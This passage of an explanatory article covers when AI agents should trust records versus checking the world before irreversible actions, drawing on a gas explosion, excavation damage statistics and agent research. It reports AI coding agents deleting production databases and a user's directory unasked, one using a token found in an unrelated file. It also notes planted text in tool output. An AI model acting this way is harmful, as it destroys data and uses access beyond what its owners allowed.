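# When AI agents should trust records and when they should check the world before irreversible actions

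## Records, observations and actions that cannot be undone

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions, such as running commands on a server or steering a digging machine, with little human direction between steps. Before acting, it usually relies on stored information, such as a map of buried pipes, a manual, a log, a database entry, or notes from its earlier work. Any of these may be wrong or out of date. The agent can often check the thing itself, but that takes time and money, and the result can be misleading. The choice between relying on the record and checking matters most when nobody can reverse the action. Excavation crews faced this choice long before anyone built AI agents. Of the two accidents described below, one happened under a street and the other in a cloud database.

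### The Lexington gas explosion

In April 2025 a subcontractor, Alfra, was installing fiber optic cable in Lexington, Missouri. State law requires anyone who plans to dig to notify the 811 telephone service. The owners of buried lines then have two working days to put locate marks, usually paint or flags, on the ground above them. Liberty Utilities, which ran the gas network, sent a locator, who marked its lines two days before the digging began, according to KSHB 41's *In-depth look at NTSB preliminary report*. Liberty also told the excavator that it had marked all its gas pipelines.

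The marking had missed a section of main. The crew therefore drilled believing that no gas pipe lay in the way, because Liberty had assured them of this and the ground was bare where a mark should have been. The Missouri Attorney General has since stated, in *Attorney General Hanaway Announces Resolution To Litigation Following Fatal Gas Explosion*, that the marks were inaccurate "due to a mapping error". This is the state's account of a lawsuit that ended in a consent judgment, and it does not describe the error, so it is unclear whether the map had once been right. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, had left the question open in its preliminary report of May 2025 and listed record keeping among the things it would examine. Press accounts of that report disagree about whether the main was capped. Bauer (2025), in *Unmarked Gas Line Cause of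 Missouri Explosion, Fatality*, quotes the NTSB as describing a "capped" main, while Insurance Journal (2025) describes an uncapped one.

Just after 4 p.m. on April 9, the drill hit the main, a pressurized four-inch plastic pipe, according to KMMO (2025). The crew saw and smelled gas, and their supervisor called 911 and 811. Firefighters arrived at about 4:20 and Liberty's staff about 20 minutes later. They tried and failed to squeeze the pipe shut. About two hours before the explosion, they measured gas at 4% in the garage of a funeral home 15 feet from the leak. Liberty had the funeral home evacuated, but nobody cleared the houses 80 to 160 feet away, and one of them exploded at about 7:42 p.m. Five-year-old Alistair Lamb died, and his father and sister were severely injured. The blast damaged 33 buildings, including three homes beyond repair, according to the mayor's count in *Lexington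 community still healing 1 year after fatal gas explosion* (Silva, 2026). Liberty paid the maximum civil penalty, $30,000.

Liberty has since been verifying its Lexington lines with satellite positioning, vacuum excavation and potholing (exposing a pipe by careful digging to see where it is). The same methods would have found the pipe in April, but only if someone had a reason to use them at that spot. A crew that potholes only where the ground is painted won't find an unmarked pipe. Somebody would have had to test the apparently empty ground along the drill's path, or Liberty would have had to check its map against its pipes before trusting it. The notification procedure did not reveal that the map was wrong, although excavators and utilities had used it correctly, with "no errors in there", according to Missouri 811's director, Randy Norden, in a KSHB 41 report carried by KTVZ.

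After the accident, contractors drilled into gas lines in Lexington again on September 25 and 26, 2025. The Missouri Public Service Commission's *Staff's Motion to Establish a Case* cites media reports that those lines were also unmarked.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, vehicles and customers. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which the hosting provider Railway keeps a customer's data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the live production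 database. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

The deletion made sense only if it would stay within staging. When Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would, without checking whether the environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. This reply, widely shared as a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model composes such an answer after the event, in response to an accusing question, and the answer need not match whatever produced the command. The command itself, which Crane prints, is stronger evidence. It identifies the volume by a string of characters and contains nothing to restrict the deletion to staging.

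The Lexington crew had a false record, but the agent seems to have had no record of the fact that mattered most. It could have tested its guess by querying Railway's live system to see which services and environments used the volume. It could also have stopped and asked Crane, which would have delayed a routine job.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains. He says Railway gave no warning that it could do more, and complains that Railway's tokens cannot be limited to particular operations or environments. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says that narrower tokens existed, including ones tied to a single project and environment, but that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token, and that the easiest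 path gave more access than the work needed. In both accounts, the owner thought of it as a token for domains, but it could erase a production database.

They also differ on the loss, partly because they wrote at different times. The day after the deletion, Crane reported that the backups had been deleted with the volume and that the newest recoverable copy was three months old. That Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers at their counters, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Then Railway recovered the data. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say that this took 30 minutes from the time they got in touch, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Crane's post had complained of more than 30 hours without a definite answer,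 so the outage lasted much longer than the repair. PocketOS and its customers got the three months of bookings back, but they lost a working weekend and some trust.

### The basic terms

A *record* is stored information about the world, such as a map, a manual, a log, a database entry or an agent's own memory. An *observation* is information obtained now from the thing itself, through a sensor, a test or a query of the live system. The gas reading in the funeral home's garage was an observation, and Liberty's map was a record. Locate marks are harder to classify because they can be based on either. If a locator finds the pipe with an instrument and paints the spot, the paint reports an observation, but if the locator measures off a distance given on a map, the paint only repeats the record. The marks in Lexington were two days old and looked like a recent observation of the ground, but according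 to the Attorney General, their error came from the map.

A record is *stale* if it was correct when written but no longer matches the world. Many other records were wrong from the start. An old date is a reason to suspect that a record is stale, but it doesn't help detect an original error, such as a surveyor's mistake on a map.

A *premise* is a fact that must be true for an action to be safe and correct. The Lexington crew needed there to be no gas main in the path of the drill. The PocketOS deletion had several premises, including that the volume served only staging and that nobody needed its contents. A *check* is an observation made before acting to find out whether a premise is true. Railway's documentation is a second record, so reading it would not have been a check. It may be a very good record, since Crane quotes its statement that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

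An *irreversible action* is one whose effects cannot be undone, or can be undone only with far more time, labor or money than the action took. Most are of the second kind, since few actions are strictly impossible to undo. Crane's customers could restore many of their bookings by hand, but this took them days of work, while the agent's action had taken nine seconds.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on how it is carried out. Until that week, a Railway customer who deleted a volume from the provider's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface, which software uses, took effect at once. Eleven days before the PocketOS case, another customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported a loss on Railway's help forum in *Postgress volume lost*. The customer had two volumes attached at the same place, deleted one through the programming interface to resolve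 the conflict, and then found that it held the production data. A Railway employee replied that such a deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window in the documentation covered only the dashboard. An agent that had read about the window but not its limits would have mistaken a permanent deletion for a reversible one. Yet Railway did recover PocketOS's data after the same kind of request, because it could sometimes restore from copies stored elsewhere a deletion that the customer could not undo. Railway has since given deletions through the interface the same 48-hour window.

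An action can start out reversible and become irreversible while people are deciding what to do. For about three and a half hours after the drill struck the main in Lexington, Liberty could still repair the pipe and residents could still leave their homes. A plan that relies on undoing a mistake therefore has to include the time needed to notice it. Backups and working in small stages can lengthen the period in which a mistake can be undone, but they have to be in place beforehand.

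### Why neither source deserves trust by default

Records can become outdated without any visible change, but these cases don't establish a general rule that an agent should believe its sensors over its files. In the Missouri Public Service Commission's *Official Case File Memorandum* (2025), staff of the state utility regulator discuss gas pipes whose only documented position is a distance from the centerline of a road. They ask the gas company Spire to verify those measurements and add further landmarks or satellite coordinates. If a city widens a road on one side, the centerline moves but the pipe does not, so the recorded distance gives the wrong location.

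But observations can fail too. Some are *noisy*, meaning that the instrument sometimes misses a pipe that is there or reports one that is not. Repeating the measurement may help if the errors are independent, but not if wet clay causes the same error each time.

Other observations are *misplaced*, meaning that they are accurate but about the wrong thing. For example, an agent might list the contents of a staging volume, find only test data, and then delete a different volume. Similarly, a locator's instrument might pick up a neighboring pipe, and the locator might then paint the mark for the gas main several feet from the main. That mark can do more harm than no mark, because it gives the crew a reason to think they know where the main is.

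An observation can also be current and aimed at the right object but still mislead because of what lies between the object and the observer. Crane most needed to know whether the data could be recovered after the PocketOS deletion, but Railway's live interface showed no backups. Abdelwahab's explanation is that the deletion had spread to the backup entries and made the backups look unavailable, although the data was still recoverable. Some observations are faked. Anyone with a can of paint can mark a street, and an attacker who controls a web page or a program's output can plant text there that reads like an ordinary status report. An agent that observes mostly through text has few ways to tell a planted report from a real one by the text alone.

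Finally, an observation can go out of date as soon as someone has made it. In a 2014 case, a contractor gave notice of a drilling job on January 30 and a locating firm marked the lines, but by February 5 snow was obscuring the marks. Staff of the Missouri Public Service Commission concluded that the drilling crew should have asked for new marks. Similarly, if an agent observes that a server is idle in the morning, its note is by the afternoon a record that may no longer be true.

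### The street trench

The following sections use one invented example. An AI agent operating an excavator has to dig a trench along a street. The city's map, which is 12 years old, shows no gas main along the trench's route. The premise is that there is no main there, and the map is the agent's only evidence for it.

Hitting a main with the excavator costs $100,000. Postponing the job costs $4,000 in idle machinery and rescheduling, whether or not anything is in the ground. The agent can check first with a surface scan or a pothole. The scan costs $500 and is right 95% of the time, so it misses 5 of every 100 mains and raises 5 false alarms per 100 stretches of empty ground. The pothole costs $1,200 and is right 99% of the time, whether or not a main is there. The agent can also rely on the map and dig at once, or hand the decision to a person.

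None of these figures comes from a real job, and they simplify a good deal. Real instruments seldom err equally in both directions, and a pothole exposes only one spot, though the example treats it as representing the whole trench. The biggest simplification is the cost of a strike. Silva's *Liberty Utilities to pay maximum penalty for deadly 2025 explosion in Lexington* reports that the town's mayor, Tom Hughes, expected the damage there to run to many millions of dollars, a sum that does not account for the death of a child. The example also gives no value for the probability that a main lies under the street despite what the map shows, and that probability can't be read off the map.

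## Listing the facts an action depends on

An agent can't check every fact before every step and still finish its work, but most steps don't need such checks. Reading a file or looking up a booking changes nothing, so a mistaken belief at that point usually wastes only time. The agent should first identify the actions that change something and find out whether anyone could undo the change. It should then list what must be true for each of those actions to be safe.

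### Sorting actions by what an undo would take

Database designers have long divided long transactions into steps, each with a second action that compensates for it if a later step fails, a pattern they call a saga. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, carry this idea over to AI agents. They distinguish actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse, actions that a further step can make good at some cost (such as cancelling a ticket for a fee), and actions with no remedy. An agent about to act also needs to know how long the remedy lasts and where it would come from:

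| Class | Example | What the undo depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Undo available | Editing a file after saving a copy | The agent can write the copy back itself, and nobody has built on the change |
| Undo for a limited time | Deleting a Railway volume, with 48 hours to reverse it | Somebody notices in time, and the window covers this way of deleting |
| Undo only from a backup | Overwriting a database copied last night | The backup is complete, sits elsewhere and works; today's entries are gone anyway |
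| No undo | Releasing gas from a struck main | Nothing helps |

The last column matters because an action that counts on an undo also depends on that undo working. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent or its owner must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. PocketOS failed the second condition because the copies existed but only Railway could restore them.

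Even when an undo works, it can erase changes others have made since the original action. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a text file, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. This removed both the program's edit and the second writer's work in all four versions of the file they tried. Merging the versions kept the later work, but the merge procedure had to leave the file unchanged when both edits fell on the same line. In a database test, they undid the creation of a table by dropping it, which erased a row added in the meantime. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so comparing it with the original state would not have revealed the loss. Zhai and colleagues list creating and deleting a file as exact inverses, but that holds only while nobody else has used the file.

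Researchers classify sent messages differently. Zhai and colleagues say that a correction compensates for a mistaken email, whereas Waghmare and Sufi treat anything deliberately delivered to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it. The stricter classification is safer for an agent because the recipient may act on the message before the correction arrives.

Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. By their draft labels, 333 tools change nothing and 115 of the other 203 are irreversible. Tools between these extremes were hard to classify. The draft labels marked 31 tools as exactly restorable, but when Sufi reviewed a sample that included all 31, with AI suggestions, only two tools in the sample received that label. The protocol's own labels can't replace this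 classification because they can mark a tool as read-only or destructive but can't record the cost or time limit of an undo.

Reversibility also leaves out how much harm an action does before anyone reverses it. An agent that switches off a shop's payment service can switch it on again, but by then some customers have left. Losing one scratch file permanently matters less than losing a firm's bookings for a weekend. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* weighs reversibility together with the stakes of an action and the agent's freedom to choose tools and keep memories. Next to an action's reversibility class, an agent should note which people, systems or places the action affects, and for how long.

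An action's reversibility is a better guide to how carefully an agent should check the facts it depends on than to whether the agent should refuse it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested automatic refusal in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Before each state-changing step, their program looked for a sequence of actions that would reverse it, scored the sequence by its weakest action, and blocked the step if the score fell below 0.8. Blocking raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved at the airline, but one of the stronger ones fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in the shop. The task score doesn't measure prevented harm, but customers often want things that nobody can cleanly reverse, and an agent that always refuses them is not doing its job.

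### The comparison that emptied a database

A command's name is a poor guide to its class. In July 2026 a developer let a coding agent, Claude Opus 5, work directly on the production database of a personal website. In a Reddit post quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer complained that the agent wiped the database "within 10 mins". *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the post in more detail. The agent had permission to run commands and repair the database's structure, and it ran `prisma migrate diff`.

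Prisma is a tool for managing the structure of databases. This command can erase data, although it sounds harmless because it compares two versions of a structure. To make the comparison, it can replay the stored history of changes in a scratch database, called the shadow database. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's address. Will Madden of Prisma explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) that the tool empties the shadow database at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt. Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for both.

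The reset affected all 22 tables. Prisma then began rebuilding the structure from a folder of change files that was out of date. Two tables were missing from the folder and were lost, while others came back empty. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other copies, but had to rebuild parts of the site.

The agent had wrongly assumed that the address led to a disposable database and that the folder was current. A safeguard that looked only for deletion commands would not have stopped it. Similarly, Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database query beginning with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, can still call a function that changes something. An agent therefore has to classify the whole call, including its addresses and options. If it cannot, it should assume the action is irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi's classifier does by default.

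Antipov blames the developer for granting unrestricted access. Madden blames the tool, in an article that promotes a new version of Prisma without a shadow database. Restricting access or removing the shadow database would have prevented this loss, but so would checking which database the address led to.

### Concentrating on the steps that change something

Evidence from simulated customer service supports checking most carefully just before a state-changing step. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025; later presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop) studied three models on τ-Bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer and uses tools to look up and change bookings or orders. Only 14–18% of the steps changed anything. For each attempt, the researchers measured how far the numbers of state-changing steps and other steps each differed from those in a successful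 reference solution.

Each extra or missing state-changing step cut the odds of success by 87–96% in the airline tasks and by 55–92% in the retail tasks. If the odds fall by 92%, an attempt with a 50% chance of success drops to about a 7% chance. Each extra or missing step that didn't change state cut the odds by 1–19%, and in three of the six comparisons this effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

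Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. τ-Bench compares the final database with the expected one, which reveals an extra cancellation but not an extra lookup. The analysis also counted steps whether or not they were the right ones. If an agent skips a lookup and then cancels the wrong booking, the mistake may be skipping the lookup, even though the cancellation does the damage. The finding is good evidence about where errors do harm, but it doesn't show that lookups are unimportant.

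The researchers' safeguard, also called SABER, uses a second model to inspect each proposed step. If the step would change something, the second model restates it in plain language, with its preconditions and intended effects, and asks the user to confirm. SABER also reminds the agent of the relevant rules beforehand and trims the conversation history so that old confirmations don't crowd out the current request. Steps that change nothing go ahead without confirmation, so SABER interrupts the user about once every six turns.

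On airline tasks that the researchers had corrected for benchmark errors, success rose for three 2025 models: from 58.5% to 78.2% for Qwen3-Thinking, from 72.1% to 80.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 78.9% to 82.0% for GPT-5. Retail results were mixed, with small losses in two of six comparisons. When the researchers tested the components separately with Qwen3-Thinking, reminders and confirmations each added about 10 points on airline tasks, and about 20 together. On retail tasks, each did better alone than the two combined. The gains thus come from a combination of methods, and asking the user is only one of them.

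The user in these tests was another language model, playing a customer who knew what they wanted and could confirm, for example, which flight to cancel. Some premises can't be confirmed by asking the people involved, such as whether a street has no gas main under it, which nobody there would know from memory. A list of premises should therefore also note who or what could confirm each one.

### Relevant, action-supporting and critical facts

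Agents that work over many sessions may hold thousands of stored facts. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three classes, each contained in the one before. A stored fact is *relevant* if its meaning is related to the task. It is *action-supporting* if a premise of the proposed action depends on it. It is *critical* if an error in it would materially change the loss from taking the action.

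Suppose the trench agent searches its files for the name of the street. It finds the map, a note on the soil, and a complaint about noise from the last roadworks. All three are relevant. The soil note is action-supporting, because the agent uses it to choose a digging speed, but if it is wrong the job only takes longer. The map's statement that there is no gas main is critical, because if it is wrong the agent could dig into one.

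A memory system finds entries by how closely they resemble the task, so it returns the widest class. That suits an agent that is still planning, since an unexpected note may be useful. But checking everything it returned would waste most of the effort. The noise complaint, for example, could be entirely false without making the trench any more dangerous.

Whether a fact is critical also depends on the action, so labeling the record in advance can't determine this. Wang and colleagues give the example of a shipping address that a customer supplied 60 days ago. An agent can reasonably use it unchecked to send printed documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable, even though the record's age and source are the same in both cases. Similarly, the trench agent's map is critical for digging but matters far less for sweeping the street.

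This scheme classifies stored facts, so it misses premises that the agent has no record of. The PocketOS agent, for example, had no record of which environments shared the volume. An agent that starts by deciding which of its stored facts to check will never reach such a premise. It has to start from the action, list the facts the action depends on, and then look for a record or an observation that bears on each one.

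### How well software can draw up the list

Wang and colleagues built a gate called AMV-Guard that works roughly in that order. A language model reads the proposed action, the plan so far, the tool's description and the retrieved memories, then proposes premises. Fixed rules add the requirements stated in the tool's published description. Each premise gets a tag for how the action depends on it, for instance directly or only jointly with another premise.

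The researchers tested this on 160 proposed actions in each of four conditions. The system found every critical premise with familiar tools, 95.9% with tools of an unfamiliar kind, 92.5% in an unfamiliar domain, and 95.0% when the information came as unstructured language. It identified the type of dependency correctly only 61.9% of the time with unstructured language, compared with nearly 100% in the other conditions. The fixed rules alone found 12.6% of critical premises with unfamiliar tools and none in unstructured language, so the system relies almost entirely on the language model outside familiar conditions.

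With familiar tools, the language model alone found 94.7% of the critical premises, but the missing ones led the gate to let harmful actions through in 10.8% of cases. Adding the rules supplied the missing premises and reduced that rate to zero. In the three unfamiliar conditions, the gate let harmful actions through in 8–15% of cases.

Every later safeguard works on the list of premises. An agent estimates how likely each listed premise is to be false, then decides whether a check is worthwhile. A missing premise gets no estimate and no check, so the agent in effect treats it as certain. The researchers note that their filter, which discards irrelevant premises, cannot recover one that nobody proposed.

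These percentages probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers identified the true dependencies by changing one proposed fact at a time in a simulator, or sometimes two, and checking whether the action's outcome changed. The simulator represented a phone, with facts such as a contact's number and whether the Wi-Fi was on. This kind of test can't count a dependency on anything the simulator doesn't represent, such as whether a colleague is still using the data.

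### The list for a trench and for a storage volume

The same procedure works without a simulator. For each candidate premise, the agent supposes that it is false while everything else is as planned, and asks how much worse the outcome would be. Here is the result for the street trench and for an invented agent that has to delete an old storage volume from a test system:

| Premise | Street trench | Storage volume |
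|---|---|---|
| The obvious one | No gas main lies in the trench's path | Nobody needs the data any more |
| Right place | The bucket is over the route that the agent looked up on the map | The identifier in the command belongs to the volume the agent means |
| Right environment | The map shows the street as built, and isn't a design drawing | The volume serves only the test system |
| Nobody else depends on it | No other crew has since run a temporary line through the ground | No other service, report or colleague uses the volume |
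| Permission still valid | The permit covers this stretch and today's date | The owner asked for this deletion and still wants it |
| Undo | None after a strike | A usable backup exists outside the volume |

People tend to remember the first row and forget the next four. The first row is about the thing itself, which often has a record. The other four are mostly about how that thing relates to what the agent is about to do, and a record of the thing seldom covers that. For example, a perfect map gives no protection if the excavator is three meters off the route, because the map doesn't show where the excavator is.

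In reports of agents destroying data, it is common for the agent to be wrong about which directory or database it is acting on. A headline in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. Madden cites a case in which a request about one database field led to the deletion of 87 tables because a settings file pointed to production. Reports like these can't show how often such errors happen, but checking usually takes little effort. Immediately before using an identifier, the agent can query the live system to confirm what that identifier refers to.

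Showing that nobody else depends on the volume is harder. An agent that watches for traffic for an hour could miss a report that reads the volume once a month. The agent may have to ask the people who could be using the volume, or detach it for a month before deleting it.

An agent may be able to do something it doesn't have permission to do. A token that can delete the volume proves only that the system will accept the command, as the PocketOS case showed. An instruction can also become outdated, like any other record. If the owner asked for the deletion in March and a colleague began storing test results on the volume in April, the agent may no longer have the owner's consent.

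Some premises matter only in combination. If a volume has two independent backups, losing either one changes little, so an agent that checks each premise by supposing it alone is false would call neither backup critical. But if both have failed, deleting the volume is permanent. The agent should therefore list "at least one backup works" as a single premise.

The trench calculations in later sections deal only with the gas main and assume that the other rows are true. A real crew could not assume that, and would also have to list water pipes, power cables and anything else underground that the gas map leaves out.

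Software can check part of the list on every run, so nobody has to remember it. According to Madden, the new version of Prisma keeps a marker in each database that identifies the current version of its structure, and a planned change runs only if the marker matches the expected version. Madden says that this also stops a change aimed at the wrong database, but that works only if the two databases have different structures. If the test and production databases are at the same version, as they often are just after a release, both pass the check, and the agent still has to find out which one it is connected to.

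## What excavation damage data show about records and checks

Excavation damage reports help show which failures are common, which a single accident such as the one in Lexington can't do. Crews across North America follow much the same procedure millions of times a year, and utilities and excavators report more than 200,000 damages annually, usually with a cause. The reports show where the procedure broke down, but they contain much less information about how often the maps are wrong.

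### How a locate request works

Before digging, an excavator contacts a one-call center, in the United States by dialing 811, and describes the place and the work. The center turns the request into a *ticket* and sends it to the companies that may have lines there. *Damage Prevention*, from the US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), explains that those companies have to find and mark their own lines. BSM Magazine's *CGA Applauds NULCA Paper on Utility Damages* reports that the locating contractors' association counted more than 43.5 million requests in one year and nearly 265 million messages to line owners, or about six owners per request.

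Each owner compares the ticket with its map. If the map shows no line nearby, the owner may reply that the site is clear without sending anyone. Otherwise a locator goes out and puts locate marks on the ground, usually using an instrument that picks up a signal from a metal pipe or from a tracer wire beside a plastic one. The tolerance zone is a strip on either side of a mark where the crew may dig only by careful methods, such as by hand or with a vacuum. The crew potholes there before bringing in the machine.

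| Step | Who does it | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Excavator | A plan of where, when and how deep to dig |
| Notification | One-call center | A record of which owners have lines in the area |
| First look at the ticket | Line owner | The owner's map |
| Locating and marking | Locator | The map, and usually an instrument reading |
| Potholing | Excavator | An observation of the line itself |
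| Digging | Excavator | The marks, the potholes and the operator's care |

A line missing from the owner's map can go undetected through every later step, as the Lexington main did. Even correct marks may not show every line at a site. The National Academies define a one-call center as a service through which owners mark "some or all" of the utilities that may be present.

The ticket also has a status that shows whether the owners have responded. According to the software company Irth Solutions, excavators complain that the status sometimes shows a site as marked when nobody has marked it. A crew that reads the status without looking at the ground is relying on a record that someone else checked the site.

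### The causes reported in 2025

The Common Ground Alliance (CGA), a trade association for damage prevention, runs the Damage Information Reporting Tool (DIRT), a database of damage to buried lines of all kinds in the United States and Canada. For 2025 it contains 221,717 unique damages, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Underground Utility Damage Worsened in 2025* (2026). Ten causes account for 86% of them. The table groups those ten by what went wrong:

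| What went wrong | Causes and their shares of all damages | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody requested marks that covered the work | No notification, 22.3%; digging outside the area on the ticket, 3.0%; digging after the ticket expired, 2.2% | 27.5% |
| Locating failed or never happened | Line unmarked through locator error, 14.2%; mismarked through locator error, 9.2%; unmarked because the owner or its locator didn't respond, 4.2% | 27.6% |
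| The excavator skipped the last check | Digging before verifying the marks by potholing, 7.2% | 7.2% |
| The digging was careless | Failure to keep clearance after verifying the marks, 14.8%; other improper practice, 6.2%; failure to shore the trench or support the lines, 2.7% | 23.7% |

Many strikes thus happen because nobody requested a check, somebody did it badly, or the crew didn't act on the result. Even perfect maps wouldn't help a crew that never asks for marks or one that hits a line it has already located.

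The Common Ground Alliance's *2022 DIRT Report* attributes 60% of the damages without notification to professional excavators, and CGA's own research found that professionals' awareness of 811 was very high, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the missing requests. Some excavators aren't required to call. PHMSA's *Advisory Bulletin on Preventing Excavation Damage During National Safe Digging Month*, published in the Federal Register, describes a contractor who was leveling ground for a parking lot in 2025. The contractor made no request because the digging was expected to stay within 16 inches of the surface, then struck a pipeline that released an estimated 2,363 barrels of crude oil. An exemption for shallow digging is safe only if the digging stays shallow and the line lies deeper. In one state that required no call for digging shallower than 16 inches, excavators caused more than 2,000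 damages in 2024.

Digging outside the ticket's area or after the ticket expires is a different failure, because the crew did ask for a check. But marks on one stretch of road don't show what is buried under the next, and after a few weeks traffic may have worn the paint away or another crew may have laid a new line.

The second most common cause is failure to keep clearance, where excavators verified the marks and then dug too close. Better information would not have helped much in these cases. A software agent would make the same mistake if it found that a storage volume was in use and deleted it anyway because the deletion was still in its plan.

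The federal figures cover only gas distribution lines, the local networks that supply homes and businesses. Their operators have reported damages and tickets to PHMSA every year since 2010. For 2025 they reported 85,606 damages on 35,813,977 tickets, or 2.39 per thousand, according to PHMSA's bulletin in the Federal Register. Excavators' practices caused 33,609 of these damages (39%), notification failures 29,472 (34%) and locating failures 20,305 (24%). Dividing the locating damages by the tickets gives 0.57 per thousand, or about one per 1,760 tickets.

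Most crews hit nothing even when the locator never comes. Appelbaum (2025) presents one gas company's figures on these "no-shows". In part of 2023 the company had 12,522 no-shows and 89 resulting damages, or about 7 per thousand. A year later, after the company was selected for a damage prevention program, it had 3,102 no-shows and 17 damages. Some of the crews presumably waited or called again, so the risk of digging without marks was higher than these rates. Still, a crew that digs without marks will usually hit nothing, and may come to think the marks are unnecessary.

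### What the damage rates leave out

The rate of 0.57 per thousand is not the chance that a gas map is wrong. A map error leads to a strike only if someone digs at that spot, the locator doesn't catch the error, and the crew doesn't find the line in time. Locators can also make mistakes with a perfect map. For all locating errors together, the relation is:

locating damages per ticket = share of tickets with a missing or wrong mark × chance that such an error ends in a strike

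PHMSA's figures give the left side of the equation, 0.00057, but neither of the numbers on the right. If one error in ten ends in a strike, 5.7 tickets per thousand have a missing or wrong mark, and if one in a hundred does, 57 per thousand do. Both rates fit the same damage count, so the trench agent can't use that count as the probability that a main lies under its street.

The overall rate of 2.39 per thousand is also hard to interpret, because a dig without a ticket can add to the damages but not to the tickets. DIRT's percentages are shares of damages, so they can change even when the quality of locating doesn't. For example, if every excavator who failed to notify in 2025 had notified and then hit nothing, locating failures would have made up about 36% of the remaining damages instead of 27.6%.

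Reporting is also uneven. Washington State requires a report within 45 days, and a law that Minnesota passed in 2024 requires most utility operators to report every quarter, according to the Minnesota Office of Pipeline Safety (2026). Elsewhere, much of the reporting to DIRT is voluntary. Telecommunications, cable television and gas lines accounted for 87% of the 2025 reports, according to Compact Equipment's *Common Ground Alliance Publishes New Damage Reporting Data*. That share may depend as much on which companies report as on which lines crews hit.

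CGA uses a model to estimate the full number of incidents, which it puts at 668,999 for 2025, about three times as many as DIRT contains, according to Water Online's *New Report* (2026). This is a high scenario, which CGA derived from the 94th percentile of consistent reporters. CGA estimates the cost at $83.2 billion a year, or about $124,000 per incident. Repairing the lines accounts for only 5.9% of the total. The average is close to the invented $100,000 for a strike in the street trench, but costs vary widely, and about a fifth of incidents account for more than three quarters of the total.

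### Bad maps behind locator errors

DIRT lists locator error and incorrect records as separate causes, and it attributes few damages to incorrect records. In 2024, lines left unmarked because of an incorrect record or map accounted for 2.16% of damages, compared with 11.94% for lines left unmarked through locator error, according to Compact Equipment's *CGA Releases 2024 DIRT Report Findings, Highlights Need for Industry Improvements*. Lines mismarked because of a bad record are a separate category that didn't reach the top ten, so its share can't have been above 2.16% either. Taken at face value, these figures mean that bad records caused at most 4.3% of damages.

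In its *DIRT Report*, the Common Ground Alliance (CGA) warns against taking these figures at face value. When it followed up on reports, it found that people often chose "locator error" because they didn't have a more specific cause. An excavator may know only that a mark was wrong. The Lexington crew, for example, could have reported only that the main was unmarked. The locator or the owner is more likely to know whether the fault lay in the map, a broken tracer wire or an abandoned line that the locator mistook for the live one. In the 2021 data, 12% of the damages from locating were labeled as incorrect maps or records, and CGA thought many more were probably reported as locator error.

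Washington's reports for 2025 have the same pattern. The Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission's *2025 End of Year Analysis* lists locator error as the cause in 201 reports of unmarked lines and incorrect records in 52. For mismarked lines, it lists locator error in 172 reports and gives no figure for records. Mismarked lines made up 8% of the state's 2,706 reports, or about 216, so at most about 44 of those could have been attributed to incorrect records. Incorrect records were therefore the reported cause of a missing or wrong mark in between 52 and about 96 reports, or 2–3.5% of the total.

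The true number could be higher. Another 426 reports gave the cause as "not listed", often with an empty comment field or a description that fitted one of the listed causes. Facility operators filed 86% of the reports. They are in the best position to recognize a bad map, but they may be reluctant to blame one because the map is their own, whereas the locator may work for a contractor.

National figures may soon separate the two causes better. PHMSA's annual gas distribution form used to sort causes into four broad groups. It now has 26 categories, as Appelbaum notes, and PHMSA took them from DIRT. The change will help only if someone compares the map with the exposed pipe before filling in the form.

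### Records compared with surveys

A survey can find errors in a map whether or not anyone has dug there. Adebiyi, Anspach and Sturgill (2025), in *Evaluating completeness and positional accuracy of traditional utility records*, compared records from the one-call system with a professional survey of the same ground for a highway reconstruction project in South Dakota. They overlaid the two and measured the length of utility line in each.

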